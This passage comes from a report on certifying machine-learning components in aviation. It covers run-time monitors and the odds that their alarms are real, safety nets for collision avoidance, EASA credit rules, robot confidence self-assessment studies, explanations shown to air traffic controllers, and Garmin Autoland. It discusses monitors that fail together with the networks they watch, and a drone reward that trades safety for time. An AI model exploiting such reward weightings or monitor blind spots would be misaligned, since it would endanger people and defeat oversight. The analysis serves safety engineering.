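| Safe state | Aircraft is within 8 metres of the centreline | Yes, given suitable sensors | Errors that no sensor shows, or shows too late |

The toy network for cruising levels can make an error that all three checks miss. After the aircraft has burned six tonnes of fuel, the network recommends an altitude 2,000 feet too high, but the input is inside the stated range, the altitude is an ordinary one, and an aircraft flying there is safe. A check against the range of the training data, which ended at five tonnes, would catch the error. Developers should therefore set a monitor's limits by both the data and the ODD wherever the two differ.

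For images, EASA suggests an out-of-distribution detector, which estimates whether an image resembles the training data, but acknowledges that this is much harder than checking a few numbers. Researchers have proposed many designs, some of which compare patterns of active neurons with those seen in training. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) sets out to unify them, with camera-based landing as its application. Such detectors often depend on training data themselves, so an applicant who relies on one may have to assure two learned components.

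The check on the aircraft's state is the strongest where it is possible, because it works whatever caused the error. A monitor can stop an aircraft at the taxiway's edge without detecting that the sun caused the camera system's error. However, the check only suits functions whose errors affect something the aircraft can measure. If PilotEye misses a glider that transmits nothing, the aircraft's other instruments show nothing wrong.

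### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose that a detector recognises 99% of the images that are outside the ODD and wrongly rejects 1% of those inside it, and that one image in 1,000 is outside. Of 100,000 images, 100 are outside and the detector finds 99 of them. The other 99,900 are inside, and it rejects 999 of those. The share of alarms that are real is

99 / (99 + 999) ≈ 9%

Most of the alarms come from images inside the ODD because those images are so much more common, even though the error rate among them is small. This surprises people because 99% sounds accurate.

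This detector would be close to useless as a warning to the crew. With a camera that takes six images a second, as Daedalean's did, it would raise an alarm about every 15 seconds, and ten of every eleven alarms would be false. The absence of an alarm is much more informative, since only about one accepted image in 99,000 would be outside the ODD.

How many false alarms are acceptable for an automatic fallback depends on how much harm an unnecessary switch does. Slowing an aircraft on an empty taxiway does little harm, so ten unnecessary slowdowns for each necessary one may be acceptable. The same ratio would be unacceptable for breaking off landings, because every go-around adds some risk and uses fuel. The same monitor can trigger both the fallback and a crew warning, but the two may need different thresholds. For instance, a system could slow the aircraft at the first alarm and alert the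 crew only if the alarms continue.

Repetition helps because each alarm is about 99 times as likely from an image outside the ODD as from one inside it. The odds that the condition is real start at 1 to 999 and are multiplied by 99 with every further alarm, so after k consecutive alarms they are

99ᵏ / 999

This holds only if the false alarms are independent. In practice, a shadow that triggers a false alarm will probably still be in view a sixth of a second later. The last column of the table shows the result if a false alarm is followed by another half the time, and a real alarm is followed by another 99% of the time.

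| Consecutive alarms | Chance that the condition is real, independent alarms | The same, persistent false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 91% | 16% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 28% |

A designer can make the alarms more independent by spacing them out, but this takes time. Errors in Daedalean's network typically lasted about three seconds. Three looks spaced that far apart take six seconds, and an aircraft at the near edge of that system's range is only about 15 seconds from the runway.

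The chance that an alarm is real also depends on the conditions. If one image in ten is outside the ODD, as might happen at dusk, a single alarm from the same detector is real 92% of the time. A monitor that reports only "violation" or "no violation" leaves the pilot to make this adjustment. *CUBICS* (2026) criticises run-time monitors for typically giving such yes-or-no signals without a measure of confidence in the probability of failure. It adds that whether the system is in a given context, such as rain or night, may also be uncertain. Experiments would be needed to find out how well pilots would use a probability.

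The 99% detection rate also needs evidence. By the formula for failure-free testing, a detector would have to recognise 299 independent examples without a miss to support that rate at 95% confidence. That is a small number, but the examples have to represent everything outside the ODD. Testers would include snow, night and fog, but they might not think of a river with two bridges, which Daedalean's system tracked as a runway.

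### Safety nets

For some functions, developers can find every error on the ground, so that no detector has to recognise errors in flight. The German Aerospace Center (DLR) researchers Christensen and colleagues call their combination of a network and its stored exceptions a "safety net". In flight, software first looks for the current input among the exceptions and runs the network only if it is not there. (EASA also writes "safety net", but for a conventional backup that takes over when a monitor finds a problem.)

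At the points it covers, the method has no false alarms or missed detections, so the network's accuracy affects the system's size but not its correctness. For the vertical collision avoidance function, the networks got 97.77% of the points right and took up about 1.4 megabytes, while the list of exceptions took up 221 megabytes. The total fits in the memory of current flight computers, unlike the full table, which needs at least four gigabytes. On a desktop computer, the system answered in less than a tenth of a millisecond, and collision avoidance equipment needs a new answer only once a second.

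The guarantee is narrower than "100% correct" suggests. In flight, the software rounds the situation to the nearest stored point. In the horizontal version, the stored distances between 25,000 and 40,000 feet are 5,000 feet apart, so the system treats another aircraft at 27,400 feet as if it were at 25,000. The original table-based system instead blends the values of neighbouring points. The combined system also reproduces any mistake in the table it copies.

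The tested functions are simplified open-source versions of ACAS X, and the horizontal one assumes that both aircraft fly at 200 feet per second, about 118 knots. The standard for the drone version covers speeds up to 600 knots. Christensen and colleagues estimate that each part of a table for the full range would have about 1.2 billion points, compared with 53,792 in theirs. A safety net also does not detect when it is outside its range, so it still needs a monitor on speed and the other inputs. This kind of monitor is easy to build because the inputs are a handful of numbers.

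Christensen and colleagues argue that a safety net meets EASA's objective on generalisation bounds because the gap between measured and actual error is zero at every stored point. EASA's draft third issue divides that objective into a bound the developer estimates beforehand and one it verifies afterwards. Christensen and colleagues say a safety net satisfies only the second, because theoretical estimates for large networks are still too loose. This looks like a weakness in the objective more than in the method, because an estimate adds little once the developer has checked every case.

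For cameras, which have no table of correct answers, monitors still have to detect errors in flight.

### When the monitor fails too, or no fallback is safe

A monitor is least useful when the same conditions cause errors in both the monitor and the network. The uncertainty estimates of Daedalean's network were far too small for some outputs on unfamiliar runways, so a monitor relying on them would have missed many of the network's errors. A detector trained on the same images as the network also lacks examples of any conditions missing from those images.

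Conventional monitors can also share faults. Glare on the lens would affect both the network in the Collins system and the monitor that searched the image for the painted line. The GPS and inertial monitors do not use the camera, but Cofer's design resets the GPS position with the camera monitor's estimate and starts the inertial monitor from one of the other two. A wrong estimate from the camera monitor could therefore spread to the other two.

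Even a small overlap matters a great deal. Suppose that a learned component gives a dangerous output once in 1,000 hours and that its monitor misses one such output in a million. If the two are independent, an undetected error occurs once in a billion hours, the limit for catastrophic failure conditions on a large aeroplane. Now suppose that 1% of the conditions that cause a dangerous output also blind the monitor. The rate becomes

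10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁵ per hour

This is 10,000 times higher and acceptable only for major failure conditions. The designer has to remove the shared cause, for example by using a sensor that works differently, because making the monitor better at everything else would not help.

Detection is also of limited use if the system has nothing safe to switch to. A taxiing aircraft can usually stop, and an aircraft on approach can go around if a pilot or a conventional autopilot can fly it. But if the only pilot has collapsed, an automatic landing system may be the last resort. Similarly, if a collision avoidance system switches itself off seconds before a possible collision, the crew loses its last protection. In such cases a designer may do better to use the doubtful output than to discard it, and the regulator then has to judge the learned component on evidence about the component itself.

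### How much credit a monitor earns

A manufacturer with a good monitor will want to develop the learned component to a lower DAL. ARP4754 allows a reduction of at most two levels, from A to C or from B to D, if the monitor is independent.

EASA has been stricter. In the 2024 paper it states that "no assurance level reduction should be performed for items within AI/ML constituents", and that it will revisit this when it has more experience. The restriction covers the trained model and the processing around it. It does not mention a conventional monitor outside that boundary, so an applicant could argue that the ordinary rules on independent protection still apply at the system level, but it is uncertain whether EASA would agree.

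If a company cannot fully meet EASA's objectives on learning assurance or explainability, it may compensate with what EASA calls safety risk mitigation, such as a monitor on the output with a conventional backup. EASA considers this more likely to be necessary for more critical functions and higher AI Levels, and it may require the mitigation to be independent of the learned component. A monitor cannot make up for gaps in the safety assessment, information security or ethics.

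EASA treats the monitor as an ordinary part of the design in its published example of the Daedalean landing system. The system disables its outputs when it detects an unfamiliar image or estimates high uncertainty, but EASA lists no safety risk mitigation because it assumes the company can fully meet all the other objectives. That assumption is optimistic, given how the network performed on unfamiliar runways.

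The FAA appears not to have published a rule on how much a monitor can lower a learned component's assurance level. The agency does ask why a safe backup should not be the primary system. For taxiing, there is a good answer, since the backup keeps the aircraft safe by stopping it and so could not take it to the gate. The question is harder to answer for a collision avoidance network whose backup is the complete table, because the table is safer and equally capable, and its only disadvantage is its size.

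The reduction in assurance level allowed for a monitor should depend on what it checks. A conventional monitor of the aircraft's state, with its own sensors and a safe backup, should receive the full two-level reduction because it limits the harm from unforeseen errors. A trained detector that examines the same images as the network should not receive any reduction until developers can show that the two do not fail together. EASA's refusal to reduce levels inside the learned component is therefore reasonable, but extending it to independent conventional protection would be a mistake.

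Even full credit would not make a difficult function easy to approve. For a camera system that lands an aircraft with no pilot in the loop, two grades of credit would bring the network within EASA's DAL C ceiling, but the company would still need a conventional backup that could land the aircraft or take it safely somewhere else.

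## Experiments on whether operators can judge what a system can do

Monitors, displays and manuals help only if they improve their users' decisions. Experiments can test this by comparing an operator's reliance on a system with the system's competence. An operator understands the system to the extent that they use it when it will do the job well and not when it will do it badly. Over-reliance means accepting a bad output, or leaving the system in control of a task it will fail. Under-reliance means rejecting a good output, or taking over a task the system would have done well.

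Researchers often ask people how much they trust a system and average the answers, but this doesn't measure how well people can judge what the system can do. Suppose four pilots each receive the same 100 suggestions, 80 good and 20 bad.

| Pilot | Good suggestions accepted | Bad suggestions accepted | Share of all suggestions accepted | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 of 80 | 0 of 20 | 80% | 100 |
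| B | 64 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 80% | 68 |
| C | 60 of 80 | 0 of 20 | 60% | 80 |
| D | 80 of 80 | 20 of 20 | 100% | 80 |

Pilots A and B accept suggestions equally often and would probably give similar answers about trust. But A can tell good suggestions from bad ones, while B accepts four in five of each. C and D make the same number of right decisions, but C's only errors are rejecting good suggestions (under-reliance), and D's are accepting bad ones (over-reliance). D's errors waste some fuel if the system is suggesting a cruising altitude, but may cause a crash if it is giving guidance to a runway. An experiment therefore has to count the two kinds of error separately and consider how serious each would be.

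An experiment of this kind also has to measure how well operators do without the system. A system that succeeds on 80% of tasks is worth using if the operator alone succeeds on 60%, but usually not if the operator alone succeeds on 95%.

### How a system can estimate its own chances

Competence self-assessment is a system's own estimate, reported to its operator, of how well it will do a given task. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) presents the most fully developed method, factorised machine self-confidence, where "confidence" means a calculated score. The method has five parts, which the table illustrates with a cargo drone.

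| Factor | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Task interpretation | Has the system translated the user's wishes correctly? | Does "as soon as possible" allow a route over a town? |
| Model quality | Does its model of the world match reality? | Are the winds as forecast? |
| Solver quality | Is its planning method good enough for this task? | Has the computer had time to compare enough routes? |
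| Expected outcome | How good are the likely results? | How often would the drone arrive on time? |
| Past experience | How did similar tasks go? | Has it flown this route before? |

Israelsen and colleagues give detailed calculations for expected outcome and solver quality, and regard the other three as harder. To assess the expected outcome, the system simulates the task many times and gives each result a value. The user sets the lowest acceptable value. Let U be the average amount by which results exceed it, counting a shortfall as zero, and let L be the average shortfall, counting an excess as zero. In its simplest form the score is

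(U − L) / (U + L)

It runs from −1, when every result falls short, to +1, when none does.

One of their examples has two equally likely results, 25 above the standard and 5 below it. If these are minutes, the drone arrives either 25 minutes early or 5 minutes late. Then U is 12.5, L is 2.5 and the score is (12.5 − 2.5)/(12.5 + 2.5), or about 0.67. An operator might take this as a two-in-three chance of success, but the drone is late on half its flights. The score is high because the drone is very early on the other half.

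The same calculation can hide a rare disaster. If the drone gains 1 point on 99 flights in 100 and loses 50 points on the other, the score is still about 0.33. Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge that quite different mixtures of likely gains and rare losses can produce the same score. For tasks that either succeed or fail, they suggest using the odds of success instead. An operator deciding whether to launch an aircraft would probably be better served by seeing the chance of failure and its consequences separately.

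An estimate made before departure can go out of date. *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2024) describes a way to update it. A wheeled robot simulates its route in advance and stores a predicted position for each second. As it drives, it calculates the probability, if its model is right, of being at least this far from the predicted position. For example, if the prediction is 10 metres along the route, with a standard deviation of 1 metre, and the robot is at 12 metres, the probability is about 4.6%. If the probability falls below a threshold (5% in the demonstration), the robot repeats the simulation from its present position and reports a new level of confidence.

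With a real robot, the check averaged 0.91 when the robot's model included the sandbags on its route. It fell to 0.60 when the sandbags were missing from the model, and to 0.26 when a box unexpectedly blocked the way. In simulated trials the check took 0.003 seconds, but each new simulation took 46 seconds on average, which may be acceptable on a delivery route but not in the last seconds of a landing approach.

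The new estimate also depends on how well the robot perceives its surroundings. A camera detected the obstacles by reading tags the researchers had attached to them, and the software added them to the simulation. If the camera had missed the box, the position check would still have found something wrong, but the new simulation would have shown a clear path.

The US military research agency DARPA has sponsored similar work on learned components. Its Competency-Aware Machine Learning programme aims to make learning systems aware of their own competence, according to *Algorithmic Robustness* (2023). *Measuring Competency of Machine Learning Systems and Enforcing Reliability* (2022) gives the programme's second-year results for one system. The system identified more than 95% of the conditions that controlled its competence. It predicted its own strategy correctly in 90% of trials when it had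 to name one strategy, and in every trial when it could give a distribution over several, which is an easier test. It can recognise a condition such as sunshine and suggest an alternative when its image-recognition network is more than 99% likely to fail. This threshold seems too high, since a supervisor would want to know about a network that is 60% likely to fail.

A self-assessment should be calibrated, so that tasks reported as 80% likely to succeed do so 80% of the time. It should also discriminate, giving higher figures to tasks that will succeed than to those that will fail. A system that succeeds on 80% of all tasks and always reports 80% is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help the operator choose between tasks.

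Suppose instead that the system reports low confidence on 25 tasks in 100, of which it would fail 15, and high confidence on the other 75, of which it would fail 5. A supervisor who does each task by hand succeeds 85% of the time, on hard and easy tasks alike. If the supervisor takes over whenever confidence is low, they together complete 70 + 21 = 91 tasks. The gain over the system alone (80) and the supervisor alone (85) comes entirely from discrimination.

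### Confidence reports in front of people

Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022), in *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, tested whether people use such reports well. Their 155 participants, recruited online, were not pilots or professional supervisors. Each had to get a simulated robot across a grid of mostly unexplored squares. Debris knocked the robot off course when it drove itself, and a crater ended the task. Participants could drive by hand, let the robot drive or give up. They started each task with five bonus points and lost all five for a failure, three for giving up and a tenth of a point for each move by hand, so they had a reason to rely on the robot when it could do the task.

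Before some tasks, participants saw a sentence such as "The green robot has good confidence in navigating to the goal". For some participants the wording came from 100 simulations of the task, and for others the computer chose it at random. Some participants also had a robot that often moved at random.

Participants failed significantly less often with the calculated reports than with none. The paper reports an effect size of 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, but its test statistic implies about 0.15. The test also treats each task as a separate observation, although each person did several, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than it looks. Participants gave up more often when they saw a report, so some of the avoided failures may have been abandoned tasks rather than successes.

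The calculated reports raised trust ratings slightly, but not significantly, whereas a robot that drove better raised them a great deal. Judged by trust alone, the reports had almost no effect. Conlon and colleagues suggest that people rated how well the robot drove rather than how well it judged itself. The study also measures behaviour as the number of moves by the robot minus the number by the participant, divided by the total. If the robot makes 30 moves and the participant 10, the result is 0.5. The measure is useful only when compared with how well the robot can do the task, since a high figure is good with a capable robot and bad with a poor one.

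The labels had the same weakness as the underlying score. Any score from 0.25 to 0.75 appeared as "good" confidence, so the drone that is late half the time and the one that loses 50 points on one flight in 100 would get the same label.

The updating method's only trial with a person was a demonstration in which its first author acted as supervisor. In ten runs, a box blocked the robot's path, the display changed to "very bad confidence", and the supervisor steered around the box and handed back control. This shows that the parts work together, but not that a supervisor who had not designed the system would respond the same way.

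The most relevant experiment with pilots is a simulator study that John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter published in 2006. It tested a neural-network aid that helped pilots detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Two groups of 15 instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches. One group knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while the other also saw how its confidence changed from moment to moment. The second group had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice, and its pilots were more likely to reverse their first response when it was not working.

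This is good evidence that pilots can use information about a system's likely performance, the part of understanding that a manual cannot supply. The pilots were experienced, the task was realistic, and the measured outcome was stalls rather than pilots' opinions. However, the pilots were given useful confidence information, and the experiment does not establish that a modern camera network can produce it.

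### Air traffic controllers and explained advice

European projects have studied explanations more than confidence reports. *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, by Westin, Borst and colleagues, describes simulations run in MAHALO, an EU-funded project on air traffic control. Thirty-four controllers in Italy and Sweden took part, and the analysis covers 32 of them. Each controller first solved 36 conflicts between pairs of aircraft by hand. Some weeks later, they received advice on similar conflicts, a new heading for one aircraft, which they could accept or change.

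The advice matched the controller's own habits, matched those of the group, or came from a model that ignored controllers' preferences and aimed for adequate separation with short detours. There was too little data to train a model for each controller, so the researchers derived the personal versions from patterns in each controller's solutions. The display also had three versions: the first showed a line for the advised heading, the second added a diagram of safe and unsafe headings and speeds, and the third also included a written explanation that gave the intended distance between the aircraft.

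The researchers expected that more information would make controllers more favourable to the advice. The extra information had no significant overall effect, and the trend was in the opposite direction. Personal advice did not consistently do best either. It tended to do well in Sweden, but in one Italian scenario controllers agreed most with the optimised advice.

The distance each controller preferred to keep between aircraft mattered more. In another Italian scenario with the fullest display, controllers whose habits were close to the optimised advice typically left its separation unchanged, while the others typically changed it by 2.57 nautical miles. Westin and colleagues conclude that more detail helped controllers see when the advice differed from what they wanted. If so, lower acceptance was a sign that the explanation worked, and acceptance is a poor goal for an explanation.

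But the experiment does not show whether controllers would catch dangerous advice, because all the advice was meant to solve the conflict and rejecting it mostly expressed a preference. *Finding automation's place within air traffic control systems*, a summary from the EU's research information service, CORDIS, does report, though, that the project's controllers were less enthusiastic about accepting every solution without first inspecting it.

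Another European project, ARTIMATION, compared ways of explaining a solution. For *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control*, Hurter, Degas and colleagues recruited 11 experts, mostly instructors, and 10 students near the end of their training. The solutions came from a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and selects candidate solutions, rather than from a trained model. Participants watched 45 seconds of traffic, studied the proposed solution for up to a minute and then drew their own.

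A plain display showed only the new routes and the instructions to give. A second added a heat map of the safe and dangerous routes that the algorithm had explored. The third, a storyboard, showed the solution step by step, with an alternative and the latest moment to act. Participants rated how easy the solution was to understand. In easy scenarios, the plain display scored 4.56 out of 5, compared with 3.67 for the heat map and 3.56 for the storyboard. In hard scenarios, the plain display scored 3.89 and the other two each scored 3.11.

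All 11 experts preferred the plain display, mainly because it let them decide faster. Six of the ten students did too. Trust did not differ significantly between the displays. Experts may have reacted more favourably to the storyboard, judging by their brain activity, but the difference was not significant.

Experience mattered more than the display, and students trusted the advice more than experts did. Experts compared it with a solution of their own, while students were more likely to say that a mismatch made them doubt themselves. That doubt is sensible if the advice is usually better than a student's own idea, but students are also more likely than experts to follow advice that is wrong. Several participants also warned that controllers who came to trust such a tool might stop checking it.

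Research on pilots is at an earlier stage or has produced less evidence about decisions. HAIKU, a European project that began in September 2022, covers six uses of AI, including two cockpit assistants, one for startling emergencies and one for changing the route (CORDIS, *Periodic Reporting for period 1*). Its designs for the emergency assistant included low-fidelity prototypes, which can show whether pilots understand an interface but not what they would do when actually startled. The JARVIS project tried a digital assistant with test pilots in simulators to study workload, awareness and trust, and was still evaluating the data when CORDIS's *Testing a new digital assistant for pilots* appeared. The assistant could support flights with only one pilot at the controls for part or all of the way.

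Stanford University (2026) announced an assistant that helps pilots diagnose emergencies, which researchers had tried in a simulator and in a Learjet 25. Mykel Kochenderfer, whose laboratory began the work, argues that getting the right information to the pilot quickly can improve safety significantly. That is plausible, but in the most informative trial, the assistant's diagnosis would be wrong and the pilot would have little time to find out.

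### When explanations mislead and when they help

The clearest evidence on how people respond to wrong advice comes from outside aviation. In 2021 Gagan Bansal and colleagues published experiments in which people judged the tone of reviews or answered law-school admission questions with advice from an AI model about as accurate as they were. Explaining the advice made people more likely to accept it whether it was right or wrong, which moved them towards pilot D in the first table.

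In 2023 Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues reported a case in which explanations helped people who were solving mazes with suggestions from an AI program. When the maze was hard, people followed wrong suggestions less often if the explanation made the suggestion easy to check. When the maze was easy, the explanation made little difference, because people could check the suggestion without it.

The difference is whether the explanation gives people an easy way to find an error. Anybody can see where a path through a maze crosses a wall. An argument for an answer to a law-school question may sound equally good whether the answer is right or wrong, and checking it can take as long as working out the answer. So an explanation is worth giving if it would look different when the advice is bad and the operator can notice this sooner than they could solve the problem alone.

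MAHALO's text passes this test for separation because controllers can quickly compare the intended distance with their own standard. ARTIMATION's storyboard mostly fails it for experts, who had their own solution before they finished reading. Controllers in that study suggested using the fuller displays for planning and training, when there is time to study them.

Confidence reports helped the pilots in icing because they pass the same test. A moment-to-moment figure changes when the aid is likely to be wrong, and a pilot can understand it immediately. A confidence report that stays high when the system is wrong fails the test, and would therefore do the same harm that Bansal and colleagues observed with explanations.

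### What the experiments leave open

These studies do not show that the gains last in service. Most of them took hours, and researchers make errors frequent so that there is something to measure. If a landing system gives wrong guidance on one approach in 1,000, a pilot who flies 200 approaches a year will meet an error about once every five years. Pilots may find it hard to keep checking every result when errors are that rare, and a test lasting an afternoon cannot show whether they do. An airline could study this by inserting rare false outputs into recurrent simulator training and recording each year how many crews notice.

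Small samples also limit what a good result would prove. If 30 pilots each met one wrong output and all 30 rejected it, this would show, at 95% confidence, only that fewer than about one pilot in ten would accept it. A safety assessment that relies on the crew to catch errors needs a better figure or another protection.

Remote supervision is the biggest gap in this research for future aircraft. The supervisors in the robot studies watched one robot and had no other task, and the controllers in ARTIMATION worked on one conflict at a time. A person watching ten drones may receive ten confidence reports and have time to read two. We don't yet know whether the reports would direct that person's attention to the right aircraft or only add to the workload.

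There is also little evidence on how people respond to a confident but false self-assessment. The 2022 robot study included random reports, which imitate a system that judges itself badly, but left them out when it compared task failures and trust with and without reports. The missing experiment would give pilots or controllers reports that are usually right but wrong at a few critical moments, and count how often they follow the wrong ones.

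A self-assessment produced by a learned model would need its own evidence for certification if the safety assessment relied on it. If pilots are supposed to take over when confidence is low, a falsely high confidence figure removes that protection, and regulators would have to treat it as a failure condition like any other misleading indication. Israelsen and colleagues say that researchers still have to work out how such self-assessments relate to formal methods of certification. Their own measure of solver quality uses a trained model to predict how a planner will perform on new tasks, so part of the self-assessment is a learned component.

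In *Improving Robot Proficiency Self Assessment via Meta Assessment*, Cao, Crandall and Goodrich trained a second model to correct a robot's first estimate of its own proficiency. In a simulated navigation task and a robot-arm task, the corrected estimates were as well calibrated as those from existing methods, and they discriminated very well even when the first estimates did not. But the second model also learned from examples, so, like a trained monitor, it may have the same blind spots as the first.

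A regulator can still test a system's self-assessment from the outside by comparing the chances of success it reports with its results. Modest claims take relatively few tasks to check. If a system reports a 90% chance of success on each of 100 tasks, it should succeed on about 90, give or take six, so the test would expose a system that really succeeds on 70%. Supporting a reported chance of 99.9% would take about 3,000 tasks without a failure, and those tasks would have to represent the unfamiliar conditions in which the operator most needs the report to be right.

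## Whether certification can stand in for an operator's understanding

Explanations and confidence reports need somebody to read them, and EASA's Level 3 includes aircraft that nobody supervises in flight. One argument holds that a regulator's approval can then replace the missing person's knowledge:

1. Today's safety assessments take credit for a person who notices failures and corrects them.
2. Advanced automation removes that person or moves them far from the aircraft.
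3. The system must therefore carry the whole burden of proof by itself.
4. Once a regulator accepts the proof, safety no longer depends on anyone understanding the system.

Safety assessments rely on people, and Level 3 removes them. But some protection can come from outside the system, such as from flying where there are few people to hit. Many people other than the operator also make decisions about a flight.

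### How much credit people get, and whether they earn it

Daedalean's landing system gives an idea of the size of the credit, because undetected wrong guidance is a major failure condition when a pilot can check it and a catastrophic one when no pilot is in the loop. On the scale for large aeroplanes, the permitted rates are 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. For both to be right about the same error, the share of bad outputs that gets past the pilot can be at most

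10⁻⁹ / 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻⁴

or one in 10,000. The looser limits for the smallest aeroplanes imply about one in 100. Regulators do not state such a figure, because they treat the crew's response as certain once specialists judge it reasonable. Nobody has shown that pilots are this good, and a study that tried to show it by counting would need about 30,000 bad outputs without a miss.

The available evidence points to much lower rates. Boeing's assumptions about MCAS failed twice, and in the radar study of collision avoidance advice, 24% of the pilots moved the wrong way. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 1999 study in which flight crews followed automated recommendations they would not have chosen themselves, and cross-checked less when automation was present. Doctors show the same tendency. According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), 40 clinicians diagnosed knee injuries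 from scans, and 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance came from following the AI. That figure is a share of the errors, so we cannot infer from it how often the clinicians accepted a wrong answer, or whether they would have done better alone.

If pilots catch nine bad outputs in ten, a display that produces one bad output in 100,000 hours leads to one accident in a million hours. A pilotless system that made one fatal error in ten million hours would be ten times safer, but it would exceed the limit for catastrophic conditions by a factor of 100.

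This comparison is unfair to pilots in one respect, because it counts only the failures that engineers listed. In October 2008 the flight computers of a Qantas Airbus A330 misread faulty angle-of-attack data and twice pitched the nose down, injuring more than 100 people. The designers had not foreseen that pattern of data, but the crew recovered and landed in Western Australia. Accident investigators also see mostly the failures that crews did not handle. Few people would have studied the fault on the Lion Air 737 MAX if its last crew had dealt with it as the crew of the previous flight did.

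Safety assessments probably overestimate how well people guard against listed failures and leave out their ability to catch unlisted ones. Unlisted failures matter most for neural networks that process camera images, because their errors are the hardest to list.

### What EASA proposes for Level 3

EASA published Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper on 3 June 2026. A blog post on its opening chapters, *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), describes two substitutes for continuous monitoring by a pilot. Under remote oversight, a person intervenes only when the system alerts them. Under delegated oversight, an independent "operational oversight system" does what an attentive human would do. EASA designed both to satisfy Article 14 of the AI Act, which requires effective human oversight.

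Remote oversight can correct only the errors that trigger an alert. If a landing system gives wrong guidance with high confidence, it does not alert the supervisor. The safety assessment should therefore give the supervisor no credit for catching such errors, however skilled the person is.

Delegated oversight is harder to reconcile with Article 14. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* interprets the article as requiring that a human be able to override the system, but not that one be present. A remote supervisor can meet that condition if the radio link works and there is enough time. With a software overseer, nobody may be in a position to override anything. EASA has some legal room, because the Act obliges it only to take these requirements into account when it writes aviation rules. It also has more time, because an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved the obligations for AI in regulated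 products to 2 August 2028. Like any run-time monitor, a software overseer can fail in the same conditions as the component it watches.

The proposal also includes a "net safety benefit", under which an applicant who shows that an AI system makes operations safer overall could develop it to an assurance level one grade lower. Regulators have traditionally considered what happens when a system fails and given no credit for the accidents it prevents. A governance board within EASA would decide whether to grant the reduction, which would never apply to the most catastrophic failure conditions and so excludes the pilotless system in the calculation above. The exclusion is understandable, because the claimed benefit depends on a failure rate that nobody can measure in advance. EASA would also let systems run in "shadow operations" to collect real-world data before anyone relies on them, which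 would provide some of the missing evidence.

EASA also extends the guidance to reinforcement learning and symbolic AI. In reinforcement learning, a model practises in scenarios that have no labelled answers, so developers express their intentions through the reward. If a delivery drone earns one point for each minute saved and loses 50 for passing too close to a person, it will accept a near miss to save an hour, for a net gain of 10 points. Inspecting the scenarios would not reveal this fault, because it lies in how the reward weighs time saved against near misses. Whoever supervises or launches the drone needs to know that weighting in some form.

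Symbolic AI, which EASA also calls logic- and knowledge-based, draws conclusions from explicit facts and rules. It differs from conventional software because engineers write the facts and rules but not every conclusion. Under a rule that an airport is suitable if it is open and its runway is longer than 1,000 metres, the system may send an aircraft to a flooded runway without making a logical error. A person can read the steps that led to the choice, which is an advantage over a neural network, but this helps only if they know that flooding matters and notice that no step mentions it.

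EASA does not appear to have published the comments it received on the proposal, or its replies. The "comment-response document" on EASA's consultation page is the form for sending comments.

### A landing system for passengers

Garmin's Emergency Autoland is a clear case of a system that regulators approve for people who understand almost nothing about it. It lands light aircraft and business jets whose pilot has collapsed. The FAA's *Emergency Autoland Overview* lists three ways it can start. Someone on board can activate it, it can detect erratic flying, steady the aircraft and take over if the pilot does not respond, or it can take over if nobody responds after an automatic emergency descent. According to AVweb's *PC-12 PRO Autoland Gains FAA, EASA Approval*, it then chooses an airport, taking weather, terrain and fuel into account, contacts air traffic control, lands, stops and shuts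 down the engine.

The FAA first certified Garmin Autoland in May 2020. By October 2026 it was in more than 2,500 aircraft of more than 15 models (Walsh, 2026, *Garmin Autoland Tops 2,500 Aircraft*).

Autoland appears to be conventional software. Twin & Turbine reports that one of Garmin's software teams developed the algorithms for its decisions, routing and landing. Plane & Pilot's *Teaching Garmin Autoland To Think Like A Pilot* says the engineers began by asking how pilots make such decisions. Neither account mentions training on data. In Corporate Jet Investor's *The greatest achievement*, a Garmin representative says certification involved demonstrating each subsystem, such as the extension of the flaps and landing gear. A neural network that did the whole job from camera images would be harder to divide into parts in this way.

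Here certification stands in for the passenger's understanding, mainly because the passenger has hardly any better choice. A few passengers do manage alone, including one who landed a King Air C90A in 2024 after the pilot's cardiac arrest, according to AIN's *NTSB* (2026). Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lone pilot collapses once in a million flight hours and that nine in ten of those flights would end in a fatal crash. A system that lands safely nine times in ten reduces the rate from 0.9 to 0.1 fatal crashes per million hours. That gain disappears if the system also causes 0.8 fatal crashes per million hours by taking over from healthy pilots. The emergency landing therefore needs only to be much better than having no system, but the evidence against harmful interference in normal flight has to be very strong. Pilots must also know how to take back control.

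Autoland's first use in a real emergency differed from the case its designers had in mind. On 20 December 2025, a Beechcraft Super King Air with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure at 23,000 feet and lost contact with air traffic control. Autoland activated and landed the aircraft safely near Denver. Its automated messages announced that the pilots were incapacitated, but the operating company later said that they were not and had deliberately left the system in control, according to AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Activation Was Crew Decision*. The company also said the pilots were ready to resume manual control if the system malfunctioned, according to SlashGear's *First Emergency 'Autoland'*.

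The flight is good evidence that the parts work together outside a test programme. It is weak evidence of reliability, since one success in one trial shows, at 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below 95%. It also did not test Autoland with only passengers on board. The flight does show that people outside the aircraft need to understand the system. Controllers heard that the pilot was incapacitated when two conscious pilots were sitting at the controls, and the local fire department was puzzled, according to AvBrief's *Autoland Saves King Air, Everyone Safe, FAA, NTSB Launch Probes*. The FAA wrote its overview partly for other pilots nearby, who may hear automated radio calls announcing an aircraft's intentions.

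### One supervisor and many drones

Drones still have a supervisor, but one who divides attention among many aircraft. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each drone sends a request for help once every 20 flight hours and that each request takes three minutes to handle. Suppose also that the drones raise an alert for 90% of their dangerous errors, and that a supervisor who is free responds correctly 90% of the time.

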